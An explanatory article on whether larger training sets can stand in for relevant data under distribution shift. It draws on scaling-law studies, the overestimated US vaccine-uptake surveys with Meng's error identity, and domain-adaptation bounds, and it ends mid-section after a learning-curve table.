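# Can More Training Data Replace Better Data? Sample Size, Relevance and Prediction Outside the Training Distribution

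## The claim that more data is enough, and the terms needed to test it

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. To build one that estimates rents, a programmer collects flats whose rents she knows, and a fitting procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its estimates come close. The model usually does well on other flats of the same sort. It may fail, sometimes badly, on flats of another sort, and the obvious remedy is to collect more examples. Researchers have argued since at least 2001 about how well this works, particularly when the extra examples merely resemble the old ones. The answer affects how much a project should spend on data, because data of a new kind is often more expensive than more of the same.

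### The case for quantity, 2001 to 2020

Around 2000, most research on language compared learning methods on collections of about a million words. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, used a thousand times more. The task was to use the surrounding words to choose between words that people mix up, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right choice, so nobody had to add labels (the correct answers attached to the examples) by hand. Banko and Brill trained four simple methods on growing portions of a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, then tested them on a million words of the Wall Street Journal, which had supplied none of the training text. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training data and was still rising at a billion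 words.

A companion paper from the same year, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, shows how easily a small experiment could have hidden this. Banko and Brill trained one method on a standard million-word collection, and its accuracy seemed to level off before the end. With the larger collection, the worst of their methods at about 20 million words beat the best at one million. A crude method that only looked up the neighbouring words was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion. Banko and Brill concluded that the field should put more effort into building larger collections and less into comparing algorithms on small ones.

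They also examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of these, the informative word nearby had never appeared in the training text, so more text might have helped. In another 42%, the nearby words did not determine the right choice, and they wrote that simply adding data would not help in these cases. An early reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, tested the claim on an even simpler task, estimating the frequency of single words. As the corpus grew to a billion words, many of the estimates stabilized, but the estimates for some words never did.

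The best-known argument that more data is enough came in 2009 from three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira. Their paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, compared an older million-word collection of text with a trillion-word one that Google had taken from unfiltered web pages. The web text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, and nobody had annotated it. They argued that its size outweighed these flaws, and that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models". They also cited a program that fills a hole in a photograph with a patch from another photograph, which worked poorly with thousands of pictures and quite well with millions.

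Admirers of the article tend to forget that its claim was about plentiful data from the task itself. Halevy and colleagues argued that speech recognition and machine translation had succeeded because people transcribe and translate every day, leaving huge records of the exact behaviour the machine is to copy. Machines had done less well at tasks without such records, such as marking the grammar of sentences.

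*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) supplied the missing measurement of how much error falls as training data grows. It covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, error followed a power law, which means that each doubling of the data removed a fixed proportion of the error. That proportion was about a fifth in the steepest case and about a twentieth in the shallowest, so halving the error would take about seven times as much data in the first case and about 20,000 times as much in the second. Better model designs lowered the error but did not increase the proportion removed by each doubling.

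Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found the same regularity in models that predict the next word of a text. They varied the training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and each doubling cut the prediction loss by about 6%. The models did somewhat worse on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web than on text like their training text, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the models improved. They wrote that transfer to such text "incurs a constant penalty". If that held everywhere, improving results on familiar text would be enough to improve results on unfamiliar text.

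The remark is broader than the evidence behind it. For the transfer test, Kaplan and colleagues compared models of different sizes, and one large model at successive stages of its training, but they did not vary the number of examples. They also trained on selected text, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, using the votes as a sign that a page was worth reading. Their result therefore provides little evidence on whether more text of one kind can replace text of another kind.

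By the mid-2020s, some of the people who had built large models doubted that scale would improve them much further. Ilya Sutskever, founder of Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that he did not expect a hundredfold increase in scale to transform everything. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, but who will probably have a lesser career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours. Sutskever was talking about data and computing power together, and he gave no measurements to support his judgment. His view is compatible with everything in the scaling papers, because a model can improve with every doubling of its data and still generalize worse than a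 person does.

### Training distribution and target distribution

The phrase "data of another kind" is vague and needs replacing. Suppose a letting website builds the rent model from 50,000 flats let in the centre of one city in 2019. The *training distribution* is the source of those records, described by how often each kind of flat and each rent occurs in it. The *target distribution* is made up of the homes on which the website will use the model, and their rents. A test on other city-centre flats from 2019 is *in-distribution*, while a test on suburban houses, or on flats let in 2026, is *out-of-distribution*.

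Write x for the input, here the description of a home, and y for the answer, here its rent. A distribution over both splits into two factors:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is how common each kind of home is, and the second is how rent depends on a home's description. Either can change between training and use.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the first factor alone. For example, the website might open a suburban service, so that family houses with gardens, which are rare in the training records, become the usual case. The right rent for any given description stays the same. A larger sample can help here if the training distribution contains some such houses. If they make up 1% of it, 50,000 records include about 500 and five million include about 50,000. If it contains none, even five million records include none, and the model has to extrapolate from flats. The two cases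 differ in *coverage*, the share of the target distribution that lies in regions where training examples exist.

*Concept shift* is a change in the second factor. In 2026, the same flat rents for a third more than it did in 2019. More records from 2019 will make the model's estimate of the 2019 rent more precise but won't reduce its error for 2026.

The kind of shift a project faces depends partly on what its records contain. If the descriptions include the address, the move to the suburbs can be pure covariate shift. If they list only floor area and the number of bedrooms, the typical rent for the same description differs between the centre and the suburbs, so the move also involves concept shift. Adding a variable such as the address to each record may then remove the concept shift, which collecting more records with the same variables cannot do.

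In *label shift*, the mix of answers changes while the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. Suppose the website also screens for fraudulent adverts, and their share rises from 1% to 5% with no change in how they are written. An advert that looks suspicious in a given way is now more likely to be fraudulent, so the second factor has changed as well as the first.

### Four meanings of "data quality"

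Recent versions of the claim that more data is enough often include quality as well as quantity. A forum post called *The Data Scaling Hypothesis* names "quality and quantity" of data as by far the most important influence on a model's performance. Patel's essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, attributes recent progress to "more and better data" and to a wider data distribution. This form of the claim is hard to dispute or test because "quality" can mean at least four things, and people who favour better data over more data do not always mean the same one.

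Better data can mean data with correct labels. For the rent model, the correct label is the rent in the signed lease, not the rent the landlord hoped for. Banko and Brill trained a model on a million correctly labelled words, used it to label more text, and then trained on that text. On the choice between "among" and "between", accuracy was 83% with 100 million words of this text and 53% with 500 million, little better than a coin toss. With a billion correctly labelled words, it was 90%. When they kept only the machine labels on which ten classifiers agreed, accuracy no longer collapsed, though it still rose a little and then slipped back.

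Quality can also mean clean and informative content, with complete descriptions, no duplicates and no garbled text. Google's trillion words were poor by this standard, but Halevy and colleagues thought this hardly mattered. People who train language models still disagree about whether that is true of web text.

A third meaning is *relevance*, the amount by which a training example lowers error on the target distribution. Unlike checking a lease or deleting a duplicate, measuring relevance requires knowing what the model is for, and an example's relevance changes when the target does.

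The last term is *diversity*, the number of distinct conditions in the data, such as districts, building types and years. Ten thousand flats from one housing estate are a large sample but close to a single condition. *ReLaG* (2026) directly compares diversity with sample size. It sorts a dataset into groups of closely related examples. Removing whole groups from the training set hurt later performance more than removing the same number of examples at random, as expected if examples within a group largely repeat one another.

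A dataset can do well on one of these counts and badly on the next. Suppose the website wants to estimate rents for suburban houses in 2026 and can get any of three collections:

| Collection | Labels | Content | Relevance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 city-centre flats from 2019, with rents from signed leases | Correct | Clean | Low | Low |
| 400 houses from one suburb in 2026, typed in by tenants | Mostly correct | Gaps and misspellings | High | Low |
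| 100,000 homes in sixty towns in 2026, with asking rents | Somewhat too high | Clean | Moderate | High |

Making the first collection ten times larger would not change any entry in its row. An auditor who looked only at labels and content would still rank it first.

### Learning curves, and a fair test

A *learning curve*, which plots error against the number of training examples, is the usual way to show the effect of more data. (The term is also often used for a plot of error over a single training run.) To draw one, Hestness and colleagues shuffled a large training set and cut it into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, starting from as little as a thousandth of the whole. They trained models on each portion and scored them all on a single validation set, which shared no examples with the portions. The shuffling was meant to give every portion the same mix of examples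 as the whole.

A curve made this way is usually an in-distribution curve, because a random slice of the existing data is free and its answers are already known, while examples from the target distribution may be expensive or, if the target is next year, may not exist yet. For the rent model, the website would hold back some city-centre flats from 2019 and measure how the error on them fell as the training set grew. The error on suburban houses in 2026 has its own learning curve, and the first curve does not show whether this second one will fall in parallel, flatten early at an error floor that more 2019 flats cannot lower, or even rise.

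Drawing the second curve takes care because a dataset's size and variety usually grow together. A team that goes from one city to ten has more records and more kinds of record, and cannot tell afterwards which of the two helped. To separate them, Banko and Brill drew sentences from their sources in the same proportions at every size, so that only the amount changed, and tested on a newspaper they had kept out of the training data. More data did help on that test, but the shift was small, because the training text already included news articles and the rule for "then" and "than" is the same in every newspaper.

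In some recent experiments with harder shifts, more data was not enough. *DIVE* (2026) trained language models to carry out tasks with software tools. In one arm of the study, all the training tasks were research questions to answer with a search tool and a browser, and the number of examples rose from 12,000 to 48,000. The gains came mainly on tasks of that kind. On most of the tests with other tools and tasks, the gap to models trained on more varied tasks was wider at 48,000 examples than at 12,000. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested whether image models could recognize familiar concepts in combinations that were absent from training. Training on up to four times as many images from the same distribution narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new combinations, but most of the gap remained.

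Both of those increases were only fourfold. On a shallow power law of the sort Hestness and colleagues measured, four times the data might remove only about a tenth of the error, and a decline that small can look flat in a noisy experiment. A convincing test needs a wider range. It also needs an in-distribution curve for the same models as a control, as in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026), which uses up to around ten million training examples. Without the control, a flat line on the target might only mean that the model was too small to learn more from any data. With those precautions, an experiment can address the old dispute by holding the kind of data fixed, increasing only the number of examples, and measuring whether error on the target distribution falls.

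## A vaccine survey with 250,000 responses a week

Estimating an average from a survey is a simpler version of the same problem, because there is only one number to learn. The people who answer are the training distribution, and the whole population is the target distribution. Usually nobody knows the true average, so nobody can measure the survey's error. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected counts of doses given in each state.

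*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran the largest with Facebook, which invited its users through their news feeds. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey randomly sampled households from the roughly 81% of a national address list for which it had an email address or mobile number. The smallest was a poll by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none.

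| Survey | Responses per wave | Total, January to May 2021 | Error in mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 | 4,525,633 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | 606,615 | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 | 11,421 | 4.2 points |

Both large surveys put the share of adults with at least one dose far too high. Their 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true figure 95% of the time, almost never did. The Axios–Ipsos intervals contained it in 10 of 11 waves. The official count was imperfect because some states reported late, but a 5% error in the count would still leave Delphi–Facebook between 14 and 20 points too high.

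The error came partly from who answered. In late March, people with no education beyond high school made up 39% of US adults but only 21% of the Delphi–Facebook sample, and they were less likely than graduates to have had a dose. The 21% is after weighting, the usual correction, which counts some respondents more heavily to make up for missing people like them. Delphi–Facebook weighted by age and gender but not by education or race. Household Pulse weighted by all four and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that rural people and supporters of one party were also less likely to answer, but neither large survey weighted for these differences.

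A small sample does not by itself prevent error. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online polls, and two of them also missed the official figure.

### Meng's identity

One of Bradley's co-authors, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, had already worked out how size and selection combine. The derivation in Meng (2018), *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, takes only a few lines. Number the people in the population from 1 to N. Let y be 1 for a person who has had a dose and 0 for anyone else, and let r be 1 for a person who answers the survey and 0 for anyone who doesn't. If n people answer, the average of r over the population is f = n/N, the fraction sampled. The survey's estimate is the average of y among the people who answered:

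$$\bar y_n = \frac{\sum_j r_j y_j}{\sum_j r_j} = \frac{\overline{ry}}{f}$$

Here a bar with no subscript means an average over the whole population. Subtracting the true average gives the error:

$$\bar y_n - \bar y_N = \frac{\overline{ry} - f\,\bar y_N}{f} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,y)}{f}$$

The numerator is, by definition, the covariance of r and y. A covariance equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of y is σ, and that of r, which is 1 for a fraction f of people and 0 for the rest, is √(f(1−f)). Dividing by f leaves

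$$\bar y_n - \bar y_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

So the error is the product of the correlation between answering and the outcome, a factor that falls as the survey reaches more of the population, and the spread of the outcome. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample as long as people answer truthfully.

Suppose 250,000 of 255 million adults answer, the correlation is 0.005, and half of all adults have had a dose, which makes σ 0.5. The middle factor is then √1019, or about 32, and the error is 0.005 × 32 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

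When a random draw decides who answers, vaccination cannot affect who is in the sample, and the correlation differs from zero only by chance. Its typical size is 1/√(N−1), about 0.00006 for 255 million adults. The middle factor is close to √(N/n) when the sample is a small part of the population, so N cancels in the product, leaving the familiar σ/√n. That is why a random sample of 1,000 is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. When people choose whether to answer, the correlation reflects their habits and does not shrink just because the population is larger. In the example, it is 80 times its typical size under a random draw, which makes the error 80 times as large too.

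The *effective sample size* is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same average squared error. For a large self-selected sample it is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

which comes to 39 in the example. Bradley and colleagues put the figure for Delphi–Facebook below 10 in April 2021.

A correlation of only 0.005 can wipe out the benefit of 250,000 responses because it reflects a large relative difference in response rates. About 11 in every 10,000 vaccinated adults answer, compared with about 8 in every 10,000 unvaccinated adults. The correlation is tiny because hardly anybody answers, but vaccinated people are nearly 40% more likely to do so, and they make up 58% of the sample instead of 50%.

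If the survey sent out ten times as many invitations and people responded as before, 58% of the new respondents would also be vaccinated. The error would stay at 8 points, which is the error floor on a learning curve, because the correlation would rise just enough to cancel the benefit of reaching more people.

| People who answer | Average error | Stated 95% margin | Chance that the interval contains the truth | Effective sample size |
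|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 points | ±10 points | about 2 in 3 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 8 points | ±3 points | under 1 in 1,000 | 38 |
| 250,000 | 8 points | ±0.2 points | practically none | 39 |
| 2,500,000 | 8 points | ±0.06 points | practically none | 39 |

The stated margin of error is about 2σ/√n. It accounts only for random sampling error, so if the sample is biased, the margin shrinks around the wrong number as the sample grows. Meng calls this the *big data paradox*: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

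Meng found the pattern in a survey of 64,600 people before the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between answering the survey and voting for Trump averaged about −0.005 across the states, while the correlation for Clinton was close to zero. In states with more voters, Trump's actual share of the vote tended to lie more standard errors away from the survey's estimate. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which applies the identity to a poll for the 2024 election, shows that if the correlation and the fraction sampled stay fixed, the number of standard errors between the estimate and the true value grows with the square root of the sample size.

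A large dataset can still be more accurate than a small random survey if it covers most of the population. Meng compared a 1% random survey in which 60% of people respond with administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records are more accurate unless their correlation is more than about 26 times that of the survey. If people are missing from both for similar reasons, he would trust the records. At 50% coverage the ratio falls to 13, and he is much less sure. Delphi–Facebook's 250,000 responses a week covered only about 0.1% of adults, far less than the records in either case.

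### The reply from the survey's designers

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who belonged to the Delphi group that designed and ran the Facebook survey, responded to a preprint of Bradley and colleagues' paper in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination and that a large sample does not guarantee accuracy, but they objected that the paper had judged the survey on a task it was not built for.

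The Delphi group started the survey in April 2020 to spot local outbreaks within days. It needed tens of thousands of answers a day to track each large city or county separately. A bias that stays the same from week to week does little harm to this kind of tracking. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew someone ill nearby correlated strongly with states' official case numbers.

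Reinhart and Tibshirani also tested how well the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate, which matters to an official deciding where to send help. The ranking was poor in late March, when the states differed so little that they were hard to rank. In simulations, they found that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well that week, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. The preprint had given an effective sample size of 20, which is too few people to rank fifty states.

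They argued that the growing error had a harmless explanation. In their model, one half of the population is half as likely as the other to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. When 15% of the whole population has had a dose, the survey estimates 18%, and when 60% has, it estimates 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12 although nobody's habits have changed. Bradley and colleagues accept in their published paper that a rising correlation need not mean that response habits have changed. But the model also weakens the defence, because its survey overstates the rise in vaccination, at 54 points instead of 45. Both of the large real surveys also significantly overstated how fast vaccination was rising.

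Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that Meng's identity assumes true answers, but Bradley and colleagues calculated the correlation between vaccination and answering from the total error, which includes error from false answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a perfect random sample whose members all claim to be vaccinated because the interviewer frightens them. The calculation would give a large correlation when there was none. The three surveys also worded the question differently. The two large ones asked people whether they had had a vaccine, while Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the options. Someone embarrassed to be unvaccinated could truthfully answer yes to the Axios–Ipsos question if they knew a vaccinated person. Nobody gave both versions to the same people, so the share of the gap that comes from wording is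 unknown.

The effective sample size is still a valid measure of total error, because a survey that is 17 points off is no better than a handful of random respondents, whatever the cause. But the objection does weaken the claim that selection caused all of the error. There is good evidence of selection, such as the shortage of less-educated respondents, but no clean measurement of how much it contributed.

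### Levels, changes and corrections

In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) estimated how well the Facebook survey measured the level of US vaccination and its change from week to week. The median effective sample size was 15 for the level and about 10,000 for the change. The median error was 13 percentage points for the level and 0.7 percentage points for the change.

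The large sample succeeds here because subtracting one week's estimate from the next removes most of a stable bias and leaves random noise, which a large sample reduces. With 1,000 random respondents a week, the weekly change would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, too large to track a rise of two or three points. Still, an error of 0.7 points is a sizeable part of such a rise, and an effective size of 10,000 is a small fraction of the answers collected.

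Yang and colleagues found the same problem in India, where it was worse. The Facebook survey there collected about 25,000 answers a week, but its estimates were 25 to 45 points too high and its median effective sample size was 2. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people was more accurate but still 5 to 20 points too high. Although the correlation was smaller for the Indian Facebook survey than for the American one (0.004 against 0.008), the Indian error was larger because the survey reached a much smaller fraction of the population.

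*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 percentage points. In 29 of the surveys, the difference from the official rate was larger than chance would explain, and most of those surveys were too high. The surveys that began before July 2021 had a median error of 2.6 points, and most of them were too low. A constant tendency for vaccinated people to respond more often than unvaccinated people therefore cannot explain all the errors.

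*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, a review by Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), describes two main ways to reduce the correlation after the data are collected. One is to estimate how likely each kind of person was to answer and give more weight to the unlikely kinds. The other is to model the outcome from people's characteristics, then use the model to predict the outcome across the population. Some methods do both, and can succeed if either part is right. All of them need outside information, such as a census or a smaller random sample, because the survey contains no direct evidence about people who did not answer.

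### From one average to many predictions

Using a model to fill in the rest of the population from a survey is already machine learning, but Meng treated predicting individual outcomes as a harder problem and left it to a sequel. An average can be right even when every individual prediction is poor. In the week when half of US adults had received a dose, a model that gave every adult a 50% chance of being vaccinated would have got the average exactly right but been useless for identifying who was vaccinated.

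Conversely, a large sample can give a poor national average and still support accurate predictions. Suppose the task is to predict vaccination from education. Delphi–Facebook had too few people without education beyond high school, which raises its overall average. But in one week of late March it still had about 35,000 of them, enough to estimate a rate for that group. If those who answered were typical of the group, the model would be accurate for the group even if the whole sample matched the country badly. This is covariate shift with good coverage, and an effective sample size of 10 for the national average would not indicate how accurate the model is.

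There would be concept shift if vaccinated members of the group were more likely to answer. The model would then learn too high a vaccination rate for the group, and another 35,000 answers from the same source would not lower it.

*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) notes that large amounts of unlabelled data often make it possible to correct a biased training sample. In the vaccine case, unlabelled data would be records of people's age, education and home district without their vaccination status. Comparing these records with the survey shows which groups are underrepresented, and so how much weight to give each response. It cannot show whether the people who answered were typical of others with the same age, education and home district. Theorists have proved bounds for predictive models that help determine how many extra examples such a correction needs and when no number is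 enough.

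## What theory says about sample size when the target differs from the training data

The best-known of these bounds comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They studied yes-or-no classification, such as deciding whether an advert is fraudulent. Theorists call the training distribution the *source*. The learning method chooses the model from a fixed class, for example all rules that add up weighted word counts and compare the total with a cut-off. For every model h in the class,

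$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)\;+\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T)\;+\;\lambda$$

The left side is the model's error rate on the target, and ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The distance term, ½d(S,T), is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on the two distributions that any single model in the class achieves. It is large when no model in the class does well on both, as happens under strong concept shift.

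The proof compares h with the best joint model, h\*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d(S,T) more often than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d(S,T) plus λ, the sum of h\*'s errors on the source and the target.

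More source examples lower only the first term, because they help the learning method find a model with low source error. The distance and λ stay the same because they depend on the two distributions and the class of models. If the distance term is 0.10 and λ is 0.05, the bound can't fall below 15% with any number of source examples.

Ben-David and colleagues estimated the distance by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which is easier when the distributions are further apart. They tested this on models that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The target was clothing reviews, and the sources were reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. Models trained on the more distant products made more mistakes on clothing, as the theory suggests. The bound's numerical value was useless, though. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was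 well above one half, which is the error rate of random guessing.

The error can keep falling after an upper bound on it has stopped falling. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and target inputs from 0 to 1, and the model only has to learn the cut-off at 0.5 where the correct label switches. Half of the source examples land between 0 and 1, where they are as good as target examples, so the target error falls towards zero at half the usual speed. The distance term in the bound stays at a half however many source examples are added, because cut-offs at 0 and at 1 disagree about every target input but only about half of the source inputs.

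### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A better proof can tighten the bound, but it still needs assumptions about how the two distributions are related. Suppose the letting website has records only from the city centre and wants to predict which suburban homes will find a tenant within a month. In one possible world all the suburban homes do, and in another none do. The city records are identical in both worlds, so a model trained on them makes the same predictions in both and is wrong about at least half the suburban homes in at least one of them. A billion city records would not change this. Assuming pure covariate shift doesn't help either, because no suburban description appears in the training data, so both worlds are consistent with that assumption.

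*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves results of this kind for any method that has no labelled target examples. Even under covariate shift, such a method has no guarantee of success unless the two input distributions are close and some model in the class does well on both.

Learning can require a lot of data even under strong assumptions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assumed a very close relationship between source and target and a small class of models that contains a perfect one for the target. The total number of examples needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also showed that most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from the target, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones, and that the labelled source sample then needs to be only its ordinary size.

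### When quantity is enough

With a linear model of the right form, theory gives a formula for the error instead of an upper bound. Let x be a home's floor area, measured from the average, and suppose that the rent is βx plus random noise with variance σ². Least squares estimates the slope β from n homes, and the variance of its estimate is σ²/(n·v_S), where v_S is the variance of floor area in the training data. If the estimated slope is off by δ, the prediction for a home of size x is off by δx, and the average squared error on the target is δ² times v_T, the variance of floor area there. The excess target error, meaning the part that comes from not knowing the slope, is therefore

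$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\times\frac{v_T}{v_S}$$

Suppose floor area has a standard deviation of 5 square metres in the training data and 50 in the target. The training variance is then a hundredth of the target variance, so the website needs a hundred times as many training homes as target homes to reach the same accuracy. It would need 100,000 training homes to match the accuracy of 1,000 target homes, which may be worthwhile if city-centre records are free. If every training flat has the same floor area, v_S is zero, and the website can't learn how rent depends on size however many flats it adds.

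With several features, the covariance matrices Σ_S and Σ_T take the place of the two variances:

$$\text{excess target error}\;\approx\;\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_S^{-1}\Sigma_T\right)$$

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives a more general formula that reduces to this one when n is large and the fitting method does not penalize large coefficients. When the features are uncorrelated, the trace is the sum of their variance ratios. With ten features and no shift, it equals 10. If just one of the ten has a hundred times the variance in the target, the trace rises to 109, and the website needs about eleven times as much data.

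Canatar and colleagues also calculated the error that remains when the training data do not vary at all in some directions. It equals the sum of the squared coefficients in those directions, multiplied by the target variance. Narrow data can still be the better choice when there are few examples. In one of their examples, the answer depended on 60 features, but mostly on 40 of them. With fewer than 60 training examples, data that varied only in the 40 important features gave lower error than data that varied in all 60, because the model had fewer coefficients to learn. With 60 or more, the broader data gave lower error.

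Predicting beyond the range of the training inputs can require far more data than the variances suggest. Canatar and colleagues fitted a wave-like curve with a model built from waves. When the training inputs covered the whole range, the model needed about one example per adjustable coefficient. When they covered only part of it, the model needed between 100 and 250 examples per coefficient to recover the rest of the curve. More data therefore made up for missing coverage, but this depended on the model having nearly the right form.

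### A model of the wrong form

Suppose the truth is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line. With unlimited data, least squares gives a slope of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,x^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=\frac{1/12}{1/12}=1$$

The line also passes through the average point, (1/2, 1/3), so it is y = x − 1/6. Its typical error between 0 and 1 is about 0.07, so an in-distribution test would not cause concern. At x = 2, however, the line predicts 1.83, while the true value is 4. More examples between 0 and 1 do not change the line. Statisticians call such a model *misspecified*, because no setting of its coefficients matches the true function.

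Adding an x² term to the model removes this error, but predicting at x = 2 still takes much more data than predicting between 0 and 1. If the measurements contain noise, the variance of the fitted curve is about 873σ²/n at x = 2, compared with an average of 3σ²/n between 0 and 1. The model therefore needs about 290 times as much data to predict as precisely at 2 as it does on average between 0 and 1. Enough data will make the prediction at 2 accurate, but only because the true curve is quadratic. The data between 0 and 1 cannot rule out a curve that follows x² up to 1 and then goes flat.

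Misspecification also explains how discarding data can help. If the model is still a straight line but the target inputs all lie between 0.5 and 1, a line fitted to the whole training set has an average squared error of 1/180 on those inputs, while a line fitted only to the examples in that range has an error of 1/2880. Discarding half of an unlimited dataset reduces the error sixteenfold because the line no longer has to fit both halves of the curve. For the quadratic model, discarding the same examples would only make the estimates noisier. Whether filtering by relevance helps therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

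### An exchange rate between source and target examples

The variance ratio is a fixed price, since each target example costs the same number of source examples however many the project already has. Hanneke and Kpotufe found that in classification the price can rise with the amount. They measure a model's *excess error*, which is how far its error rate lies above that of the best model in the class, and they call ρ a *transfer exponent* if for some constant C every model in the class satisfies

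$$\big(\text{excess target error}\big)^{\rho}\;\le\;C\times\big(\text{excess source error}\big)$$

With ρ = 2 and C = 1, a model within 0.01 of the best on the source is sure to be within 0.1 of the best on the target. If the source and target labels are equally noisy, n source examples are then worth roughly n^(1/ρ) target examples:

| ρ | Worth of 10,000 source examples | Worth of 1,000,000 source examples | Source data needed to double the worth |
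|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 times as much |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 4 times as much |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 16 times as much |

The result assumes that the class of models has limited complexity and that the best model for the source is also the best for the target. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which can matter a great deal at realistic sample sizes. For example, when inputs ranged from 0 to 2 in the earlier example, ρ was 1 but C was 2, so a million source examples were only as useful as half a million target examples.

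An exponent of 2 can arise naturally. Suppose homes above a certain floor area need a special licence, and the model has to learn the cut-off. The target homes are spread evenly, but the training homes thin out near the cut-off, with a density proportional to the distance from it. Among n training homes, the number within a distance t of the cut-off is then proportional to nt², so the nearest is typically about 1/√n away. With n target homes, the nearest would be about 1/n away. A million training homes therefore locate the cut-off about as well as a thousand target homes. The error still approaches zero as the training set grows, but most of the million homes are too far from the cut-off to be informative.

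The exponent depends on the direction of transfer. If the evenly spread homes are the source and the thinned-out ones the target, it is 1. It can also fall below 1. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) also notes that source data can then be more useful than target data. This happens when the source has more examples close to the boundary between the classes, or cleaner labels, as laboratory data might have compared with field data. So relevant data do not have to look like a random sample of the target. Similarly, Canatar and colleagues searched for the best distribution from which to draw 30 training images of handwritten eights and nines. The distribution they found favoured typical, well-formed digits, and it beat drawing at random from the target. But a distribution tuned for a small sample could do worse than random drawing once the sample grew.

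ρ is usually unknown in advance, but Hanneke and Kpotufe show that a project can often manage without it. Their procedure buys labelled examples from both distributions in rounds, doubling its spending each time. It uses a pool of unlabelled target inputs to check whether either collection has narrowed down the choice of model far enough, and stops as soon as one has. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the total cost is close to that of buying only the better-value kind of example from the start. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe the procedure as theoretical, and it assumes that one model is best for both distributions.

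### Error floors and a few dozen relevant examples

When the best source model is not the best target model, Hanneke and Kpotufe's guarantee for source data gains a constant, namely the excess target error of the best source model. The guarantee then has the same shape as a formula that people often fit to learning curves:

$$E(n)=E_\infty+a\,n^{-b}$$

Here E_∞ is the error floor, a sets the size of the error that more data can remove, and b sets how quickly that part shrinks as data is added. Suppose a and b are both 0.5 for city-centre and suburban training records, but the error floor on the target is 15% when training on city-centre records and 5% when training on suburban ones.

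| Examples | Target error, city-centre records | Target error, suburban records |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 10,000 | 15.5% | 5.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 15.05% | 5.05% |

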